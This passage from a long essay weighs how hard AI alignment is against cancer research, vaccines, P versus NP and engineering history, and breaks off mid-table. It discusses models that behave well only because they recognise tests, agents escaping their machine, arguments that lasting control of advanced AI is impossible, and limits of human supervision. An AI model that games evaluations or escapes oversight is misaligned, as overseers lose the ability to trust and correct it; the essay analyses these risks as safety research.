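The case against is that nobody knows whether the training acts on the cause. It rewards good behaviour, but a model could behave well either because it has the right aims or because it has learned what its developers check. A vaccine's effect is easier to confirm, since a protected child doesn't catch the disease. Much of AI safety also depends on the people around the model, such as the OpenAI leaders who didn't grasp the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. Making an organisation better at noticing warning signs is more like teaching reading than developing a vaccine. People who download a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing requests.

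The rule holds fairly well for routine misuse of a model that its developer controls, but poorly for alignment, where researchers don't know the link between cause and effect.

### Can people agree that it worked?

The next rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* gives the example of polio in the United States, where cases fell from almost 58,000 a year at their peak in the early 1950s to none in 2000. Clear results helped doctors, parents, schools and insurers work together without a common plan. By contrast, Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that methods of teaching reading had become more effective, even over a century.

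Some AI safety work produces clear results. Testers can count how often a model helps with a forbidden request, or check whether an agent escapes from the machine it is supposed to stay on. In its later tests, OpenAI found a hundredfold drop in attacks. This is clearly an improvement, though people can disagree about whether it is enough.

Researchers have nothing comparable to count for the most serious AI risks. No AI has caused a worldwide catastrophe, so nobody can show that a safety method has made such catastrophes rarer. Researchers have to use substitutes such as test scores, which can mislead in the same way as cancer survival rates. A score may rise because the test got easier, or because models learned to recognise it. A misaligned model that behaves well in every test would be like a malaria carrier who feels fine. A method that did prevent a catastrophe might also get no credit.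 Pielke notes that vaccines already have this problem, because they have worked well enough that few parents have ever seen polio.

This seems to be the rule that AI safety fails most clearly. Better tools for inspecting a model's internals could change that, much as a blood test reveals a carrier, if researchers could show that the tools detect known cases of hidden misbehaviour.

### Is there a working core to improve?

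The last of the three rules is that research helps most when it improves a standard technology that already works. Vaccination has been such a technology since Jenner, who found it through trial and error "guided by folk wisdom", as Sarewitz and Nelson put it. Later researchers had two centuries to make it safer and extend it to other diseases. Teachers have never had a comparable technology to build on, so each new method of teaching reading more or less starts again.

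Human feedback and Constitutional AI arguably give AI developers a working method to build on. They have made models much more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers, and researchers can improve them with each new generation of models. People who place alignment near the easy end of Olah's scale are in effect treating these methods as AI's equivalent of the cowpox vaccine.

But a core method has to work on the problem at hand. Doctors in 1971 had surgery, radiation and drugs, which all worked on some cancers, yet after decades of improvement most advanced cancers were still incurable. Training on human judgements may likewise fail on work that people can't check. So we have a core method that works for today's models, but nobody knows whether we have one for much stronger models.

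### When a problem becomes easier

Sarewitz and Nelson thought that research on a problem that doesn't meet their rules is still worth funding, but only as a search for basic knowledge. They thought governments shouldn't expect or advertise quick success. This advice is unwelcome for alignment, because AI companies are not waiting for that knowledge.

Their rules don't have a strong record as forecasts. Hill reports that they applied the rules to climate change in the same article, and recommended research on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air over research on low-carbon energy. Since then the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 90%, while air-capture machines remove far less than a thousandth of the world's emissions. Governments did spend much more on solar power, so this isn't a fair comparison. Solar power also had a standard core, the silicon cell, so someone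 else applying the rules might have picked it. Two careful people can read the same rules differently, which is a reason not to put much weight on any verdict about AI.

A discovery can also change how hard a problem is. In 1790 people were inoculated against smallpox by a crude method that killed about one patient in fifty and could start new outbreaks. Six years later there was a vaccine. Researchers later found that a virus, HPV, causes nearly all cervical cancer. There is now a vaccine for HPV, so preventing this one cancer, out of more than a hundred, has become a matter of vaccinating teenagers. AI safety could also be solved in pieces, with misuse or escape from a sealed machine solved well before deception. But nobody in 1971 could have predicted which cancer would be solved first, and the HPV vaccine took another 35 years.

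## P versus NP and impossible tasks: the hard end of the scale

The computer scientist Stephen Cook presented the paper that introduced the P versus NP problem in May 1971, the same month Nixon set out his plan to conquer cancer. The American cancer death rate has since fallen by about 28%, but nobody could claim comparable partial progress on P versus NP.

### Checking a seating plan and finding one

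Suppose you want to seat 20 guests around a table so that no two enemies sit side by side. If someone hands you a plan, you can check it by looking at 20 pairs of neighbours. Finding a plan is harder. There are about 61 quadrillion ways to seat the guests (19!/2), and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about two years to try them all. With 30 guests it would need 140 trillion years. Cleverer methods are much faster, but nobody knows one that stays fast for every guest list as the party grows.

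P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think the answer is no.

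A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be quick to solve. *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives the example of pairing up 40 students so that every pair gets along. There are more than 300 billion trillion pairings, but in 1965 Jack Edmonds found a fast method that avoids trying them all. Proving that P and NP differ means showing that no fast method, known or unknown, exists for problems such as seating students around a table so that all neighbours get along. Finding one would prove that P and NP are equal, because the seating problem is "NP-complete", meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

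### Three barriers

Since 1971 theorists have shown that thousands of practical problems are NP-complete. They have also proved that several families of argument cannot settle whether P equals NP. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), this sets P versus NP apart from other famous open problems.

Many early proofs about computers worked by having one program simulate another. Such a proof usually still holds if every program can also look things up in the same magic answer book. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one answer book that would make P equal NP and another that would make them differ. So a proof that works whatever the book contains can't settle whether P equals NP.

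In the 1980s researchers turned to circuits, networks of simple AND, OR and NOT gates. Alexander Razborov proved in 1985 that no small circuit of only AND and OR gates can solve a certain NP-complete problem. Extending the proof to circuits with NOT gates would have shown that P and NP differ, and many people expected a full proof soon. But in the 1990s he and Steven Rudich showed that most proofs of this kind, which they called natural, would also provide a way to break ciphers widely believed to be secure, so those proofs can't exist if the ciphers are secure.

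Some newer methods got past the 1975 barrier on other problems by translating logic into algebra. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that these methods can't settle P versus NP either.

Ruling out bad approaches is progress, but it doesn't show how much work is left. In June 2026 Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that there was no viable approach, and that he didn't expect a proof in his lifetime from people or machines. Hiring a thousand more mathematicians might produce the right idea sooner, but no manager could tell them what to work on.

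More staff can help with other hard mathematics when somebody already has a route to a proof. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000, concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban developed a very complicated programme for showing that the theory is mathematically sound. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that with "ten Balabans" the work would have been done by the 1990s.

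### How long conjectures take

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, recorded when people posed and resolved conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, which means about half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after someone posed them. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in the next ten years, however long it has been open.

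An earlier forecast shows why the sample has to include unsolved problems. In 2010 *New Scientist* used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Leaving out every problem that was still open made mathematicians look faster than they are. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used 144 conjectures, of which 84 were open, and found that about 1% of open problems were solved each year. They still put the chance of settling P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. A 1% annual rate gives that figure if counted from 1971, but the problem was still open in 2012, and the same rate gives only 11% for 2012 to 2024. They say they also allowed for a growing number of mathematicians, which would justify a figure above 11%.

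Lists of famous problems are biased in other ways. A conjecture proved within five years seldom becomes famous, so the lists make mathematics look slower than it is. But people may also forget old unsolved problems, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The first probably matters more for alignment, since most questions in safety research are not famous conjectures and some take only an afternoon to answer.

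### AI mathematics in 2026

With the 117-year half-life, we would expect one of the seven Millennium problems to be solved between 2000 and the start of 2026, and one was. AI systems then began producing proofs of problems on the list.

Early in 2026, AI was still helping with a collection of lesser problems mostly through enhanced literature search, according to Scientific American, though models had found at least two original proofs. In June Fortnow saw a "huge chasm" between problems like these and the Millennium problems. Three months later OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved one of the Millennium problems by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down.

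Most of the new proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A successful check shows that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the real problem and that the written paper matches the code. The table shows how much of this work outsiders had done by late November.

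| Announced | Claim | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI: fluid equations can break down (Navier–Stokes) | A Cambridge team found that the Lean code and the paper don't match, but its leader thinks the code does solve the problem |
| 26 October | OpenAI: Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound | Five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean statement matches this half of the problem; the other half is open |
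| 26 October | OpenAI: Kakeya conjecture true in every dimension; Exponential Time Hypothesis false | OpenAI released the proofs for experts to study |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude: Riemann hypothesis true | Reports conflict |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster: fluid equations can break down with no outside force | None reported |
| 23 November | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately: VP and VNP differ | None reported |

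The Yang–Mills result has the clearest outside confirmation, although OpenAI chose the physicists who confirmed it, and they don't claim to understand the full written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians' complaints about the secrecy and the nearly unreadable papers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists have certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the same newspaper, says nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the Lean statement matches the real problem. It also quotes an Oxford mathematician who was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

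VP versus VNP is the closest of these problems to P versus NP. It is the question of whether a computer can calculate a quantity called the permanent efficiently using only additions and multiplications. For a two-by-two grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. Changing the plus to a minus gives the determinant, which can be calculated quickly for a grid of any size. Anthropic's model has produced a claimed proof that no fast method exists for the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's warning that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." In RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, an Oxford computer scientist says the results might bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that settling it would probably take new approaches.

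Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that P versus NP was still open on 28 November. It also reports that Aaronson believes AI companies are withholding results about encryption, but these results are rumours until someone publishes them.

If the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both hold up, the old half-life is a poor guide to the future. It implied a chance of about one in 2,000 that two or more of the six remaining Millennium problems would be solved in one year. But nobody can calculate a new rate yet, because companies announce their successes and rarely their failures. Fortnow says that for every problem AI has solved, there are hundreds on which people have tried it without progress.

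### Showing that a task is impossible

A long record of failure can't prove that a task is impossible. People tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, one that does useful work forever with no supply of energy. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs in 1775, but physicists established the conservation of energy only in the 1840s. After that, they could reject any such machine without looking for its flaw, because a machine can't give out more energy than it takes in.

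Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem can't be solved, using logic rather than physics. Suppose a checker could read any program and its input and always determine correctly whether the program would eventually stop. We could then write a program, T, that reads another program's text and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is yes, T runs forever, and if the answer is no, T stops. When T is given its own text, either answer is wrong, so no perfect checker can exist.

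An impossibility proof needs an exact statement of the task and of what counts as a solution, and it has to cover every possible method. A reader of Fortnow's post pointed out that Turing managed this in a short argument, so having to rule out infinitely many methods doesn't by itself make a proof hard. Another reader replied that Turing had the easier task because he ruled out all methods, however long they run, while a proof that P and NP differ must rule out the fast methods but not the slow ones.

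Even when a task is provably impossible, people can often still get much of what they wanted from it. Anyone can see that a ten-line program with no loops will stop, and programmers can use restricted languages in which every program does. The team behind the seL4 kernel proved much more than that about its own code. Problems that are hard in general can be manageable in practice. Fortnow reports that by 2009 computers had found the shortest route through more than 10,000 cities, an NP-complete task. Some clocks provide most of what their owners would want from perpetual motion without breaking the law of conservation of energy. They run for years without winding because they draw energy from changes in the temperature or pressure of the air.

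Lipton (2009), in *are impossibility proofs possible*, compares a misleading impossibility proof to a wooden fort whose defenders forgot that attackers might use burning arrows. Such a proof holds only if people are limited to the actions it assumes.

### The case that lasting control is impossible

Some people think controlling advanced AI is a task of this kind. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has collected impossibility results that may apply, wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof or even a rigorous argument that the problem is solvable.

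According to the argument, controlling an AI requires observing what it is doing, predicting the effects, comparing them with what is safe, and correcting the AI in time. Each step has limits. Sensors miss things, small forecasting errors can grow into large ones, and a system that keeps learning will later run on code that nobody has seen yet. Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, also implies that no method can tell for every possible program whether it will ever do some particular harmful thing. If these limits leave some risk each year, control will eventually fail.

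A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on the AI having bad aims. Suppose machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without people. Those whose side effects help them survive and spread will become more common, as in natural selection. Machines tolerate temperatures and air that would kill us, so given enough time they may change the planet in ways that suit them and not us. On this view, selection will eventually overcome any correction people build in.

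The usual reply is that one workable design is enough, so we don't need a method that works for every possible AI. Nobody can build a checker that determines whether any given program will stop, but many people have written programs that do. Similarly, developers could look for a design they understand well enough to trust, and build only that one.

This reply refutes the claim that Turing's theorem alone makes safe AI impossible, but it doesn't show that a suitable design exists. An AI that is switched off is safe, so a suitable design also has to be useful enough that people don't build something more dangerous instead. Today's developers also train their models rather than writing them line by line, and training doesn't guarantee a design that anyone can analyse.

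The fact that some risk remains also doesn't mean control will eventually fail. If the chance of losing control is 1% every year, the chance of keeping it for a century is only 37%. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, roughly as the risk of flying did, the chance of never losing control is about 86%. The impossibility argument holds only if the risk stops falling. The selection argument gives a reason why it might, but has no measured rates and no exact definition of "control" or "safe". It seems far from a proof, though still a good reason to be wary of machines that can reproduce without people.

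### Believing that alignment is like P versus NP

Someone can place alignment near P versus NP without thinking it impossible. They have to believe that most current work won't carry over to AI systems far more capable than people, and that success requires an idea that nobody has had yet or that only a handful of researchers are pursuing.

Neither belief is enough on its own. If present methods will fail but researchers know how to go about replacing them, alignment is more like Balaban's programme or Apollo, and extra staff should help. If an idea is missing but present methods still give some protection, alignment is more like steam power, where engineers made boilers safer before anyone finished the theory of heat.

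Much present safety work relies on people judging what a model does, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people judging them. This is the main reason to doubt that the work will carry over to future models. It is a serious argument, but not a barrier in the complexity theorists' sense. Baker, Gill and Solovay proved that a family of methods could not settle P versus NP, and nobody has proved anything similar about human feedback or tools for inspecting models. These methods have so far remained useful as models have grown, though all of that experience comes from models that people could still partly check.

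The belief that alignment needs an idea nobody has found yet is harder to assess. Safety in most fields has come from many layers of protection and many repairs, so someone who expects alignment to be different has to explain why all the layers would fail together. The best explanation is that a system much cleverer than its makers could find a way past every layer. This is plausible if the system is trying to get past them, but less so if its training has mostly worked.

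AI might also find the missing idea, since models can apparently now produce proofs that people failed to find for generations. Mathematicians can accept a proof from a model they don't trust, because Lean checks the steps and people only need to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly. But nobody can yet write such a formal statement for alignment, so a company that asked its model for a solution would have to judge the answer some other way, and checking it might be as hard as finding it.

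## Problems fitted to human abilities and problems set by nature or circumstance

Unlike P versus NP, most famous technical problems have been solved. Rob Bensinger made this the first reason for hope in his 2018 list, *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment*. He called alignment "just a technical problem" and said humanity has a remarkably good record of solving those, including many that looked crazy to attempt.

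Bensinger also explained why pessimists about technology are so often wrong. A single success makes even ten thousand failed attempts irrelevant. People are also bad at noticing how much they don't know, so someone who thinks hard about a problem and finds no solution can easily conclude that none exists.

In a chapter he drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that "Nature does not match her challenges to your skill," or to your resources or the time you have to think. His example is a tenth-century peasant with tuberculosis, who had no chance of inventing a cure and died. He thought the same could happen to the whole human species.

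He pointed out in the same chapter that stars, chemistry and life were all once considered beyond science, so he wasn't claiming that hard problems stay unsolved. Lord Kelvin, a great nineteenth-century physicist, thought the way living things direct matter was infinitely beyond scientific inquiry, and biologists have since explained much of it.

So Bensinger and Yudkowsky can both be right. Bensinger's record consists mostly of problems that people chose to work on, while Yudkowsky was talking about problems that people face whether they choose to or not. Yudkowsky's point removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't imply that the next problem will be hard. If nature is indifferent, some of its problems will be easy, as smallpox was compared with malaria. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, another piece from 2008, Yudkowsky admits that he used to believe, without ever putting it into words,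 that human extinction was not allowed. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they assume that because technology has done so much good, no new technology could do enough harm to outweigh it.

How much the record says about AI safety depends on how problems got into it.

### How a problem comes to fit the people who solve it

Some problems are within our abilities because someone who knew the answer set them. A physics student who has to work out how fast a ball leaves a ramp can ignore the bending of the ramp, because no examiner would set a question that took a week of computing. An engineer designing a roller coaster can't ignore bending on those grounds, because no one chose the problem to be solvable. Most people meet their first few thousand technical problems at school, where every problem has an answer that takes less than an hour to find, so we may all have learned to expect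 the same outside school, where it doesn't hold.

People also pick problems that look solvable. Kennedy's advisers did this with Apollo, and thesis supervisors do it when they steer students away from topics that would take thirty years. But they can only choose by how hard a problem looks, and some problems turn out to be much harder. *On Really Trying* quotes the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who adapted Kennedy's line about choosing the Moon because it was hard into a credo for programmers, who do things "because we thought they were going to be easy".

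When a problem turns out to be too hard, people often change it. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* describes a tradition in computer science of taking a problem that is very hard in theory and finding a version that is easy or useful in practice. One of its examples is the CAP theorem, which implies that a database with copies on several machines must either refuse some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers when the network between them fails. Engineers couldn't get around the theorem, so they accepted slightly weaker guarantees. Google's Spanner refuses requests during some failures, but its network is so reliable that users rarely notice. Other databases keep answering, let the copies disagree for a while, and later merge them automatically.

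We rightly remember this as a success, since the users got what they needed, but the problem solved was easier than the original. Simplifying a problem in this way helps with AI safety only if solving the easier version still removes the danger.

Bensinger tried to reshape alignment in this way. In the comments under his list, he divided it into two problems. The first, which has a deadline, is to get a limited AI to do a single task that would stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. The second is to use AI to bring about a wonderful future, which people could work on at leisure afterwards.

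A reader objected that alignment isn't a technical problem yet because nobody has defined it well enough. People contradict themselves about what they want and disagree with each other. Another reader answered that the makers of self-driving cars didn't wait for philosophers to settle whether a car should put its driver's life before a pedestrian's. They aimed for cars that rarely crash and obey traffic rules, and improved from there. The first reader replied that a slightly wrong definition might be worse than none if the AI is powerful enough.

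Bensinger's division deals with much of this, since an AI that does one limited task doesn't need a full account of human values. However, he has a drastic task in mind, which is to stop everyone else in the world from building dangerous AI. An AI that could do that would be very capable, so limiting the AI to one task may not make the problem much easier.

### The failures people forget

The record of solved problems can also look better than it should because people forget the failures. Dozens of people tried to build flying machines before the Wright brothers, and few people today could name three of them. Anyone who cites the Wrights to show that determined inventors succeed has picked the example after learning the outcome. Nobody in 1900 could have known which inventors would succeed.

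In his own list, Bensinger wrote that a surprisingly large number of the problems MIRI had solved were ones that researchers elsewhere had called impossible even in principle. He later gave the example of logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. This is some evidence that experts call things impossible too readily, but it leaves out any problems that experts called impossible and MIRI failed to solve. Another reader asked how many of these results people outside MIRI considered interesting.

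A better argument in the same list was that very few people had worked on alignment by then, so one couldn't infer much about its difficulty from the lack of a solution. A short record of failure, like a short record of success, is weak evidence of how hard a problem is.

In the extreme case, a failure kills everyone and leaves nobody to remember it. Some philosophers call these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" and argue that they make catastrophes look rarer than they are, just as a survey of living mountaineers would understate the danger of climbing. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record doesn't have this bias. Either way, our record of surviving our inventions tells us little about AI, because hardly any technology before 1945 could have killed everyone.

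### A toy model of the record

A model with made-up numbers can give us a rough idea of how much it matters that people choose their projects. Suppose people attempt only projects that they judge to need between 100 and 100,000 person-years. These estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so as many projects fall between 100 and 1,000 person-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. The true difficulty can be anywhere from a hundredth of the estimate to 100 times it, again spread evenly on a log scale. People are willing to put up to a million person-years into each project.

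A project that people judge to need 10,000 person-years or less will always succeed, because even if the estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the project needs no more than the budget of one million. A project judged to need 100,000 could actually need anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million. That range covers four factors of ten, and the last, from 1 million to 10 million, is over budget, so the project fails 25% of the time. For estimates between 10,000 and 100,000, the chance of failure rises evenly from zero to 25%, averaging 12.5%. A third of the projects are in this range, so about 4% of all projects fail and 96% succeed.

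If nobody filtered the problems and their true difficulties were spread evenly on the log scale from 100 to 100 million person-years, the budget would cover four of the six factors of ten, so people would solve 67% of them. If a deadline left time for only 10,000 person-years of work, they would solve two in six, or 33%. The same deadline would also lower the chosen projects' average success rate to about 63%, with the chance of success falling evenly from 100% for those judged to need 100 person-years to 25% for those judged to need 100,000.

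| | Budget of 1,000,000 person-years | Deadline that allows 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen projects | 96% | 63% |
| Unfiltered problems | 67% | 33% |

The people in this model are equally able in all four cases. Someone who looked only at their record with chosen projects would expect them to fail about one time in 25, but they fail two times in three on an unfiltered problem with a deadline. The deadline adds about as much to the failure rate as the loss of the filter does.

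A high success rate can come from choosing problems well or from forgetting failures, and nobody can tell which from the rate alone. Suppose people take on every unfiltered problem with the full budget, and then forget nine out of ten failures. Out of 100 problems, they will remember 67 successes and about three failures, a success rate of 95%.

### What the model leaves out

The exact percentages depend on assumed ranges. If unfiltered problems took up to 10 billion person-years instead of 100 million, people would solve 50% of them instead of 67%. If judgements of difficulty could be off by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, about 11% of chosen projects would fail instead of 4%. The direction of the effect doesn't change, because choosing problems helps whenever people judge difficulty better than chance.

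Budgets aren't fixed either. A society that cared a lot about a problem might spend far more than the model allows. Apollo probably used more than a million person-years, and it succeeded because the government kept paying.

The model also counts every person-year as equal, no matter who works it or when. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky cited a rule of thumb that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. If that is roughly right, 2,000 newcomers working for five years can't replace 200 people working for fifty, even though both come to 10,000 person-years. He expected that a sudden hundred million dollars for AI safety would lead a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals, and that most of the result would be noise. The field has many more experienced people now than in 2006, so the worry is weaker, but it still applies to anyone who hopes to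 make up for a short deadline by hiring.

More seriously, the model omits any harm from failure beyond the wasted work, and it has nothing like a first critical try. It also leaves out impossible problems and partial successes like the progress doctors have made against cancer.

In the model, chosen projects do well because people examined them first and judged them manageable, not because choosing a project makes it easier. If researchers examined an imposed problem with equal care and judged it to need 10,000 person-years, its prospects would be as good as those of a chosen project with the same estimate. AI safety lacks a trustworthy estimate. People have made estimates, but nobody knows whether they are right to within a factor of 100, because nobody has yet solved a similar problem and compared the effort it took with the estimate.

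### Baumann's argument from freedom of design

Asking who chose a problem also raises the practical question of how much of it people can still change. Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing the risk of extreme suffering in the future, thinks they can change almost all of the AI alignment problem. In *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, he compares it with an employer's problem of getting staff to serve the company's interests. The employer has to take human nature as it is, but Baumann argues that AI developers have complete freedom to set a system's internal structure, its goals and its dealings with the outside world.

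He uses "narrow alignment" to mean that AI systems behave broadly as their operators intend, with occasional faults like those in ordinary software. He expects companies to spend heavily on it once the problem becomes obvious, because a powerful system that doesn't reliably do what you want isn't worth much. He also expects warning signs and thinks some have already appeared. He says nobody is working against a solution except people who want to misuse AI, whom he treats as a separate and less hopeful problem. His own reasoning puts the chance of success at about 90%, but he lowers it to about 80% out of respect for thoughtful people who disagree.

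He also points out that only one approach has to work. If researchers had ten approaches, each with an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if all ten relied on people being able to judge what the AI does, they would all fail if people couldn't, and the chance that at least one would work could be close to 20%. The researchers would also have to find out which approach worked before relying on it.

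Yudkowsky (2006) had also argued that one workable design is enough, provided its designers understand it. Civil engineers only need to design one bridge that will carry a 30-ton lorry, and they can add a safety margin, but they succeed because they choose designs they understand. He worried that people would instead build AI by accumulating methods that work, without deeply understanding the result, and would then expect, without good reason, that it would be friendly.

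That is a fair description of how companies now train large models. Bensinger makes the same complaint in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a much gloomier piece from April 2023. He says current machine learning mostly lets developers influence behaviour that stands in for the features they want, rather than design those features directly. They also can't supply realistic training examples of the worst outcomes, because that would mean letting an AI kill people to teach it not to.

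Baumann's "complete freedom" is too strong. Developers choose the training data, what to reward, which tools a model can use and what it can reach. These choices matter a great deal, but they don't let developers write down a model's goals and install them. Baumann concedes in a footnote that controllable systems may perform worse, which he treats as a problem of cooperation between developers, outside narrow alignment. But if the safest design is also the weaker one, a company afraid of losing customers may never use the freedom he is counting on.

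### Are AI systems random draws?

Developers also choose what a model learns from, and most of it is human writing. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, thinks this removes one of the main reasons for pessimism. On his account, Yudkowsky and his colleagues argue that nearly all of the vast number of possible minds would want things incompatible with human survival, so a new AI almost certainly would too. Gyges compares this to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than assembling them from scratch. The proteins that let us see green and red, for example, are about 96% the same, so a small change can turn one into the other.

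AI developers train each model on human data, aim it at things people want, and start from a model much like the last one, so the minds they build aren't a random sample of possible minds. Gyges similarly points out that the problems people try to solve aren't a random sample of all possible problems. They tend to resemble each other, so a method that works on one often works on the next.

Bensinger disagrees. He argues that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some enormously ambitious technical goal would very probably kill everyone if carried out, because so many of those plans involve seizing resources and removing threats. He thinks current training produces something more like a random plan of that kind than like one a group of brilliant people would make. Training on human text doesn't reassure him, because a system can predict people without resembling them, as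 a weather model does with clouds.

Gyges is right that we can learn very little about the minds training produces from the number of possible minds. Anyone who argues that training will go wrong has to make a claim about training. But a model that learned from human writing learned about cruelty and fraud as well as kindness, and Gyges notes that plenty of human values would be bad for humans. He also claims only that it is hard to see how a series of small steps could suddenly go badly wrong, unless researchers greatly misjudge how big a step they have taken or how well they understand what they have. Boiler owners who raised the pressure from 10 pounds per square inch to 30 misjudged both, and so did Boeing with the 737 MAX.

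### Whose deadline?

Developers decide how capable to make their systems and when. In this respect AI safety is more of a chosen problem than cancer, which kills people whether or not anyone is ready to treat it. If the problem looks too hard at one level of capability, developers could stay at a lower level until they know more, or build systems that are good at only a few things.

Companies mostly choose their next model for other reasons, without first assessing the safety problem that comes with it. Early aircraft builders had to solve at least some of the safety problem to have a product, because a machine nobody could control wouldn't stay up. An AI model can be useful and profitable before anybody knows how to align its more capable successors, so developers don't have to solve that problem first.

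Competition then sets the pace. Bensinger's emphasis on this has changed. In 2018 he thought that rational, well-informed developers would have extremely good incentives, and that developers were racing because of bias and missing information rather than any deep conflict of interest. By 2023 he was stressing how hard it is to make a system robust while also moving faster than many less careful competitors. The two views are compatible, since informed developers might behave well and uninformed ones might still set the pace.

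He has consistently separated the deadline from the difficulty. In 2021 he wrote that, given enough time, people could probably achieve any practical goal in computer science, including reliably aligning systems like today's. In 2023 he said he would be outright optimistic if he learned that AI able to do all of science was 200 years away. A 2026 essay, *How hard a problem is alignment*, is more optimistic about the difficulty but still treats the deadline as a concern. Its guess is that researchers have done 10–20% of the work but, at the present rate, won't finish before superintelligence arrives. It recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

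The toy model illustrates roughly how much such measures could help. On an unfiltered problem with a deadline that allows 10,000 person-years, doubling the effort raises the chance of success from 33% to 38%, and a tenfold increase raises it to 50%. These gains look small because the model assumes that we don't know the difficulty to within a factor of a million. If we already knew that the field was 15% of the way through a problem of known size, doubling the work it could do before the deadline might well determine whether it solved the problem in time.

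People can change a deadline that comes from competition by negotiating with a rival or passing a law that binds both sides, but they can't change how fast xenon decays or when Mars is in position for a launch. For a safety researcher at one company, the deadline is imposed. It is largely imposed on that company's managers too, because other companies may carry on if they stop. Companies and governments could change the deadline together, so whether to call it chosen or imposed depends on how likely they are to act together, which is a political question that comparisons with solved engineering problems can't answer.

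### Supervising systems that know more than we do

Human limits make another part of the problem hard, and no company chose those. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that training depends on human judgement at every stage. People select the data, say which answers they prefer, audit the finished system and watch over it while it works. The paper lists five bottlenecks:

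- people's judgements are biased and change with the context
- people hold different values and argue about them
- they have limited attention, and can only check so much
- they find it hard to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- they can't verify work that is beyond their expertise

Several of these problems would exist even if AI never got any smarter. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a supervisor who can properly review 100 will see 1% of them. More supervisors, better tools, or AI systems that pick out the actions most worth checking would help. But adding supervisors won't help when the work is beyond all of them, such as a proof that none of them can follow.

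Voudouris and colleagues think that psychology and the social sciences can do a lot to extend what human supervision can achieve, and they may be right about the bottlenecks involving bias and attention. Those fields have long studied how people misjudge things and how groups can correct each other. They have much less to offer on judging work that no human understands, because such work didn't exist until recently.

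Physics determined how hard steam at 30 pounds per square inch pushed on a boiler plate, but the boiler's owner chose to run it at that pressure. Similarly, human limits determine how hard it is to supervise an AI system of a given capability, but developers choose what capability to build. If competition leaves them no real choice, both the difficulty and the date are imposed, and AI safety belongs in the bottom right corner of the toy model's table. If they do have a choice and use it to stay within what they can supervise, AI safety may belong somewhere near the top left.

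### Scoring the cases

Bensinger's two essays show how much depends on what we compare AI with, since they draw different conclusions from much the same history of engineering. In 2018 he drew hope from comparing alignment with technical problems in general, where the record is good. In 2023 he compared it with complex safety-critical software, particularly new software, and said we should start out pessimistic because robust versions nearly always lag far behind non-robust ones.

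The table below puts the same six questions to every case. An asterisk marks an entry that informed people dispute.

| Case | Who set the difficulty? | Could people survive failures and learn? | Did tests match real use? | Was there an opponent? | Did theory come first? | How long did success take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Mostly people | Yes | Yes, for strength | No | No | Over a century |
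| Apollo | People, who picked a reachable goal | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes | 8 years |
| Mars probes | People chose the goal, nature the conditions | Yes, at the price of a probe | Partly | No | Yes | About 40 years to become reliable |
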